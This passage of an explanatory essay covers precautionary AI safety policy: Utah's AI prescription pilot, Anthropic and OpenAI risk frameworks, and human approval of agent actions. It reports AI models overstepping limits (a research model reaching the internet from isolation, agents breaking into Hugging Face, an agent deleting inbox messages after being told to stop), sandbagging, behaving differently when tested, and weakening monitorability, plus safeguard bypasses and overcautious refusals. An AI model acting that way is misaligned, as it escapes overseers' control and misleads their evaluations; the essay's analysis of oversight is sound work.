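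A fair comparison would be difficult even with more data. According to the Office's memo, nobody knows how the people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients. They may be healthier, or they may have no doctor and would otherwise have run out of medicine. The published results also don't include an error rate for ordinary renewals, the equivalent of the clerks' error rate in the refund shop.

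### Scope creep

Mello has also warned of "scope creep". In a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary quoted by TechTarget, she argued that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

Doctronic wants to expand what its AI can prescribe. Its founders told Fortune that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. Pavelle has said the company would also like to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe. The agreement makes it hard to expand without the state noticing, because the AI may renew only the drugs on the list and the Office's director must approve any change to the plan in writing.

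The staged approach gives less protection against changes to the AI itself. Doctronic plans to update the AI regularly and use clinical outcomes in training, but the agreement doesn't require the AI to return to phase one after an update. Requiring some of the reviews to be repeated after each major update would address this.

So far, Doctronic's limits have tightened, with fewer drugs and more cases to approve, but the state's wider program has grown. On 5 October 2026, the Office announced three more healthcare pilots, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One lets an AI from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels, which Doctronic's AI has never been allowed to do for any drug.

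Writing new acne prescriptions is a bigger task than renewing existing ones, and Utah set separate conditions for Nolla instead of simply extending Doctronic's permission. Two doctors must approve each of Nolla's early prescriptions. To advance, the AI's decisions must match its reviewers' at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a condition that rules out treatment, such as pregnancy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla met with the medical board before getting approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

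Doctronic's AI would fail the 95% test using its first reviewers' figure of 91% but pass using the 97% figure, so a pass mark is useful only if the agreement also specifies how to calculate the score. Nolla's pass mark is not very demanding. HealthDay reports that Nolla's first phase covers 100 patients. If the AI disagreed with reviewers on five of them, its true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 10%. The state can accept this uncertainty more easily for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, than for heart drugs.

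### The end of the first year

Doctronic's AI was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it seven months after launch. In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal it recommended, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). There is no evidence that the AI renewed prescriptions without doctors in the agreement's first year, although early headlines had described it as doing so.

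The agreement's 12 months ended that month. It allowed Doctronic to request one extension of up to a year, and the Office's more recent guidance allows two. Under that guidance, continuation is not automatic, and the Office decides whether to grant it. On 4 November, HealthDay reported that the state had kept the program after the board's protest, but gave no details of an extension. If the Office did grant one on the amended terms, the AI began its second year with the same limit on its autonomy, two fewer drugs, and a requirement to reach 250 prescriptions in each medication group that had not yet done so.

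## What do frontier AI developers do when they cannot rule out a danger?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test a model before release and treat it as dangerous if the tests don't rule out the danger. They cannot always gather evidence as Utah did, by keeping doctors in control of renewals in the meantime. One of their main worries is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody can run a pilot to find out how often that happens.

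*Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the 2025 policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needed stronger safeguards if it reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one.

The refund shop could calculate its 2% limit, but Anthropic's announcement gives no number for "sufficiently far", so someone at the company has to decide how wide the margin should be.

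The argument for the rule is based on option value. A developer can remove safeguards that prove unnecessary, but it cannot take back instructions for a weapon or recover a stolen model.

### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined whether the model needed them. It had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but warned that models in the near future might. Anthropic ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed anything stronger than ASL-3.

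The announcement contains no test scores, so readers can't tell from it how close Opus 4 came to the threshold. Anthropic also had a practical reason to start early, even if Opus 4 was probably harmless, because it could practise running the safeguards before it needed them. In a longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had begun preparing because it expected a growing risk that upcoming models would meet the threshold.

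Some of the safeguards limit what users can get from Claude. Programs called classifiers check users' messages and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They target extended help with making a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also searches past conversations for attempts to get around the classifiers and pays outsiders who find ways around them.

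Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run Claude without any classifiers. Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, for instance, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy, which would give security staff time to notice.

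The ASL-3 protections had little effect on most users. According to Anthropic, the classifiers moderately increase the computing power needed. They also sometimes block legitimate questions, which probably affects chemists and biologists most. Anthropic's safeguards plan allows it to give some users access to models without these classifiers. The company also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

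### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses websites, runs code and carries out multi-step research. OpenAI classifies a system as "High" capability in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but would treat the agent as High anyway.

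The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. But it scored below the median expert on questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures. Seven other experts thought the agent could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

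None of these tests directly measured whether the agent had reached the threshold. To do that, OpenAI would have had to compare novices who used the unrestricted agent with novices who didn't. The scores may also have been too high, because the agent might have found some answers online instead of working them out, or too low, because better prompting might have revealed abilities that the testers missed.

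OpenAI's main argument was that small improvements add up. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was somewhat better. A developer that compares each new model only with the last one can cross a threshold in steps that are each too small to cause alarm. The precautionary label avoids this, but it also means that OpenAI treated the agent as High before any single test showed that a model had crossed the threshold.

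In an OpenAI study, novices with science backgrounds outside biology answered questions about producing two biological agents, once with ordinary search engines and once with a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent. They did not use the unrestricted agent.

| Quiz | Score without the agent | Score with the agent | Difference, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% | +5.8 ± 9.0 points |
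| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% | −0.9 ± 12.2 points |

The margins in the last column treat the groups as independent. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, at least 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that there wasn't one. The results don't rule out a smaller effect. On the abrin quiz, the agent could have raised scores by up to 15 points, a third of what people scored without it.

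The safeguards again burden some users more than others. OpenAI trained the agent never to give detailed, actionable help on "dual use" topics, which include work that could lead to either a vaccine or a weapon. A first monitor picks out conversations about biology, and a second checks whether the agent's answer is safe to show. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, but 35% of what it flagged was safe. The share of false alarms could be higher or lower in ordinary use, because most biology questions are easier to classify than those in the test set, but far fewer of them are dangerous.

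Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious. OpenAI planned to give a less restricted version to vetted customers in areas such as biodefence. That version would answer dual-use questions in detail but still block help with weapons.

According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent analysis, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT Agent was the first time it had argued that a system was safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. That argument depends on how well the safeguards work, which is also uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found seven ways to bypass them that worked across a wide range of questions, and these still worked in early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven but acknowledged that people might find others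 after release.

### What the current rules require

The precautionary label soon became routine. OpenAI used almost the same wording in the *GPT-5* system card for gpt-5-thinking, one of its next models. By December 2025, the company assumed in its planning that new models could pose a high risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025).

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could open up new routes, and it also needs safeguards during development. An uncertain result at the Critical level can therefore delay development as well as release.

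In August 2026, OpenAI found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and it applied its strictest controls because of that possibility. It already knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it collected evidence from smaller runs.

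OpenAI applied the same reasoning to single alarms. Its monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

In the same month, OpenAI said that its safety framework was out of date and that the company was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's newer rules add *safety cases*, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use.

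Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in a similar way about the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions. It breaks the argument into claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low. This suits uncertain evidence better than a single pass mark, because a reader can challenge each claim separately. But it leaves more to judgement, because no test result automatically decides the matter.

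Outside reviewers can check that judgement only if they see the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the independent evaluator METR, had only the internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

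### OpenAI's pause and the offline training rule

On September 20, 2026, a research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on October 1.

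The pause was a response to a definite fault, but the restriction that followed is a conservative default. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security as the reason.

After the July break-in, OpenAI first reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. When it had AI agents look for weaknesses, they found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then closed the connections, which was a reasonable response.

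The models now practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet, so losing access to it may matter little. But a stored page can't show how a real website, or the people behind it, would respond to an agent. Developers have to gather that evidence later, when the model has wider access and mistakes do more harm.

OpenAI widens access to its models in stages. It first uses a model only in isolated research environments, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally offers it to the public. A model needs a safety review before each move. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees can connect a model to the internet and internal systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the product. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed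 more time to meet its standards, and the company accepts that the reviews slow releases.

It can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the alert targets from August still apply, people could take up to an hour to give that order, so deciding sooner would help more than stopping the output faster.

OpenAI says it will restore internet access when better safeguards justify it, but Engadget notes that the company did not describe those safeguards. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also lacks such a description.

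### Slowing the spread of new models

Governments have also begun to seek staged releases. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Limiting who can use a model reduces the harm an undiscovered weakness can do, but the developer also learns less about the people left out.

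Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an earlier delay, before a new model helps build its successor. AI already does part of this work, and Amodei worries that each generation could speed up the next until people no longer understand the models they are releasing. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei proposed in November 2026 that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

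A fixed wait is easy to check, and a developer can't shorten it by choosing favourable tests. But it helps only if people use the time to study the model and someone can act on what they find, so the power to extend the wait is as important as its length.

How far a developer falls behind by waiting depends on whether its competitors also wait. Amodei wrote that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if each delayed progress by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models.

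David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued more fully that rules for companies with large legal teams would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complained that Amodei had not explained who would keep the regulator honest.

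Amodei's essay answers part of Sacks's charge, though the essay came first. In passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that companies should stay liable for harm even if they follow the new rules, and that states should be free to pass stricter ones. A company trying to protect itself would more likely ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also apply to Anthropic, but not to a start-up whose models are well behind the frontier. The charge is stronger against the plan's audits and resident evaluators, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a new competitor can.

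Trump had objected on nearly the opposite ground in September, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI that people can't control, according to Common Dreams's *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

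The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government would have to find a danger before it could act, whereas the developers' own rules apply even when a danger merely cannot be ruled out.

### Why more tests may not settle the question

A poor score on a test of dangerous abilities doesn't prove that a model lacks them. The testers may have failed to bring them out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed sandbagging among the risks it was still developing ways to test for.

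A related problem with tests of behaviour is that the model may suspect it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. If testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no misbehaviour, the usual upper confidence bound on the misbehaviour rate is 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 provide evidence of how it acts when it doesn't, and the bound rises to 7.2%. If it kept suspecting tests that often, the testers would need about 25,000 scenarios to get back to 0.3%, and no number would be enough if it suspected a test every time.

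The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 fits this worst case, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect by using tools that read a model's internal activity. It found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Even the 43% figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change. The criticism is fair, because that effect determines how far anyone should discount the other results. If test awareness hardly changes what the model does, 1,000 clean scenarios are strong evidence again. Anthropic could estimate the effect better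 by comparing the model's choices in the same scenarios when it does and doesn't suspect a test.

Developers can also watch what models do in real use, where there is no test for the models to detect. Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer that waits for clearer evidence may therefore find the next model harder to monitor.

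### Does commercial pressure weaken the rule?

If the evidence stays unclear for years, a company has a growing incentive to change the rule. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios they feared their leaders would put profit ahead of safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

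Changes to the frameworks give the staff some reason for concern. OpenAI's 2025 update moved persuasion from the framework to other policies, so an unclear result on persuasion no longer triggers the framework's safeguards. The update also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed and announces the adjustment publicly. Even so, this clause is the clearest sign of competitive pressure, because it makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on what its competitors do.

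The post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that Anthropic also altered an earlier promise around the release of Claude Opus 4. A commenter asked whether the company had technically broken the promise, since it had only treated the model as if it had reached ASL-3. A precautionary label can create a loophole, because the model gets the safeguards but any other duty that depends on a definite finding may never apply. A developer could close the loophole by attaching every duty to the label itself.

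In 2026, Anthropic also revised its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. Better knowledge of the risks is a good reason to revise a threshold, so a revision alone doesn't prove that a company gave in to pressure. A revision is more worrying if it comes just as a model is about to cross the old threshold.

Both companies have also accepted expensive delays. OpenAI stopped its most important training for 11 days. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay. A company responding only to commercial pressure would not have done this, though a public delay may also help Anthropic's case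 for a law that slows its competitors.

The law does not yet prevent the companies from loosening these rules. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties and uses its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic likewise wrote a separate framework to comply with a California law and kept its own policy.

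Outside evaluators working inside a company could at least make a quiet change harder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to give them the same access as employees. OpenAI's November agreements with four organisations offer less, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from their reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

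## Does requiring human approval make the system safer?

Prior approval prevents a loss only when the reviewer notices the error. Suppose a check costs c dollars, the agent errs in a share p of cases, reviewers catch a share r of those errors, and each error costs L dollars. A check pays for itself only if c is less than p × r × L. The refund shop's 1.5% threshold for checking holds only if clerks catch every error. If they catch only half, a $3 check pays for itself only if the agent errs in more than 3% of cases.

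Requiring approval is harder to justify because the shop can also switch the agent off. With checks, the agent earns 4 − 3 − 200p(1 − r) dollars a case, so it loses money if clerks miss errors in more than 1 in 200 cases.

| Share of errors clerks catch | Checking beats not checking if the error rate is above | The checked agent makes money if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | Any rate |
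| 90% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 75% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |
| 13.6% | 11% | 0.6% |

Prior approval is the shop's best choice only when the error rate lies between the two limits, which are 1.7% and 5% at a catch rate of 90%. At a catch rate of 75% the range disappears, and below that the shop always does better by letting the agent work alone or switching it off. In general, for prior approval to be the best choice at any error rate, the catch rate r must be higher than the cost of a check divided by the agent's saving, a ratio of 3/4 here. This assumes that clerks never reject a good refund and make no mistakes when they work without the agent. It also leaves out what the shop learns from the checks, so a short pilot with prior approval can still be worthwhile with weaker reviewers.

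The earlier comparison of four policies also assumed that reviewers catch every error. If clerks caught only half the errors, requiring a clerk's approval for all 10,000 refunds would lose an average of $9,000 instead of earning $10,000, and even permanent autonomy would do better.

Approval also fails if the agent can act without waiting for it. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A model may not follow an instruction to ask first, so the software around the agent has to block its actions until a person approves them.

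### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Habituation* is the gradual loss of attention to a recurring prompt when the right answer is nearly always yes.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on how often people miss dangerous commands when they supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a test environment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked through sessions knowing they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early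 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default for many users. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Those who had seen 50 prompts may also have been working faster than the others, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But even if the shop's clerks caught four times the share that the testers did, they would catch 54% of errors, less than the 75% they need.

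People did much better in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

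The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. Requiring approval for each action blocked roughly 60%, and automated review blocked roughly 54%. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that automated review works better than human approval.

The excessive actions in Yan's experiment were also far more common than the single planted command in Anthropic's. People probably check more carefully when they keep finding errors. If so, approval becomes less useful as the agent improves, both because there are fewer errors to catch and because reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

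Asking less often did not solve the problem either. The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

Automation bias can also affect people who study each case with care. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so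 the experiment doesn't show how radiologists work with a real product over months.

Training does not seem to stop people from relying too much on AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received wrong advice in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

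In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered each question before and after seeing the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the AI's cited sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

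These numbers are small, and physicians the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, the results suggest that if the refund shop's agent attaches a relevant-looking clause from the returns policy to a wrong refund, a conscientious clerk may be more likely to approve it.

### Where the 93% approval rate comes from

People who argue that approval prompts don't work often cite the figure that users accept 93% of them. It comes from Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which mentions it in passing and gives no sample size or time period. By August 2026, Anthropic put the share at 97%.

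Neither figure measures how many errors users miss. If 97% of an agent's proposals are good, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 97% of them. The rise from 93% could mean that Claude's proposals improved or that users paid less attention. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so the same users do reject some requests. But they may reject a plan that contains no error, because plans are partly a matter of taste.

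Other research suggests some reasons why people approve so much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often review prevented one.

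### From approving to monitoring

Experienced users may have stopped approving each action because they supervise by interrupting instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for fairly new users.

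Anthropic thinks users shift from approving actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. New users rarely need to interrupt Claude because they can reject a bad action at the approval prompt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

The data fit this account but do not show that monitoring catches as many errors as approval would. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), but in 17% of cases they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions the users stopped or missed. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet.

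All these users chose one company's product and mostly used it for programming. Those who reached 750 sessions liked it enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Programmers can test code before they release it and can usually restore an earlier version, but a manager monitoring refunds cannot undo one once a fraudster has the money.

Anthropic also claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The turn length that only one in a thousand turns exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already have done more. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell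 from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

The claim is plausible for programming, but this evidence doesn't show whether the refund shop's limits are too tight. Longer turns show that users allowed more autonomy, but they don't measure how good the results were. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful when failed attempts do little harm, but the shop needs one that fails in fewer than 2% of cases.

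Anthropic argues from these findings that laws should not require people to approve every agent action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its data suggest a more selective rule. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A firm that required approval only for those would send its reviewers fewer than one action in a hundred. However, Claude classified the actions, and it looked at each one separately.

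A series of harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal this. A clerk might approve three $40 refunds on different days without noticing that they are all for the same $40 parcel.

Automated checks miss some harmful actions too. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, auto mode let 17% of them through. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

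### Do people and AI decide better together?

Requiring human approval helps only if a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI at the task, and hurt when the AI was better. A reviewer can therefore make a good system worse, for example by rejecting refunds that customers deserve.

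Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the first analysis, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

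This is a demanding comparison, because a firm often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better. The results also varied widely between experiments, which covered many kinds of joint work besides approval. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only a small sample at each step. Still, two mostly separate sets of studies now agree, so a firm shouldn't assume that adding a person improves an agent's decisions.

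An experiment with 227 radiologists helps explain why combining human judgment with AI disappoints. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had the radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Seeing the patient's history did, which shows that people can use information the AI lacks.

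Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, which the paper calls *automation neglect*. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. As a result, the predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

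Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite of automation neglect, so radiologists can trust an AI too much in one setting and too little in another. A shop can't tell from either experiment which mistake its own clerks will make.

If radiologists can't learn to avoid these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although it can't show that the division caused them. The refund shop could let the agent settle ordinary late parcels and send unusual claims to a clerk, who would decide without seeing the agent's recommendation. The clerk would have to assess those claims from scratch, but couldn't simply approve whatever the agent recommended.

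### Good results can hide a worsening agent

Effective reviewers make it hard to notice when an agent gets worse, because their corrections keep the final results good. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*. In his example, the agent is right 66.7% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The final output is therefore right 90% of the time, which makes the agent look 35% better than it is.

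Suppose the refund shop's clerks catch 90% of errors, and a software update doubles the agent's error rate from 2% to 4%. The share of refunds that reach customers with errors rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. An audit of 500 completed refunds would find about two errors instead of one, a difference nobody would notice. If the shop took the 0.4% as proof that the agent was ready to work alone, it would remove the clerks and start losing $4 a case.

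Azevedo measures masking by dividing the success rate after correction by the rate before it. This works badly for a reliable agent. If the agent is right in 98% of cases and clerks raise that to 99.8%, the ratio is only 1.02, even though the clerks removed nine in ten errors. The shop should compare error rates instead.

The shop can fix this by scoring the agent's work before anyone corrects it and basing the agent's autonomy on that score alone. It would save each proposal before a clerk sees it, then have someone else judge a random sample, including proposals that the clerk approved. In a sample of 500 proposals, the update would raise the expected number of errors from 10 to 20, which is much easier to notice. Azevedo supports this approach with theory and simulations, but no firm's results yet show how well it works.

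Counting the clerks' rejections takes less work but leaves out the errors they miss. If clerks reject 1% of proposals and catch half of all errors, the agent's real error rate is 2%. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, it would be more than 7%. The shop has to know its clerks' catch rate to make this correction.

### Testing the reviewers

The shop can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest that banks should occasionally show reviewers a proposal that is wrong but harmless, and intercept it if a reviewer approves it. The published figures from Utah show how often doctors agreed with the AI, but not how many planted errors they would have caught.

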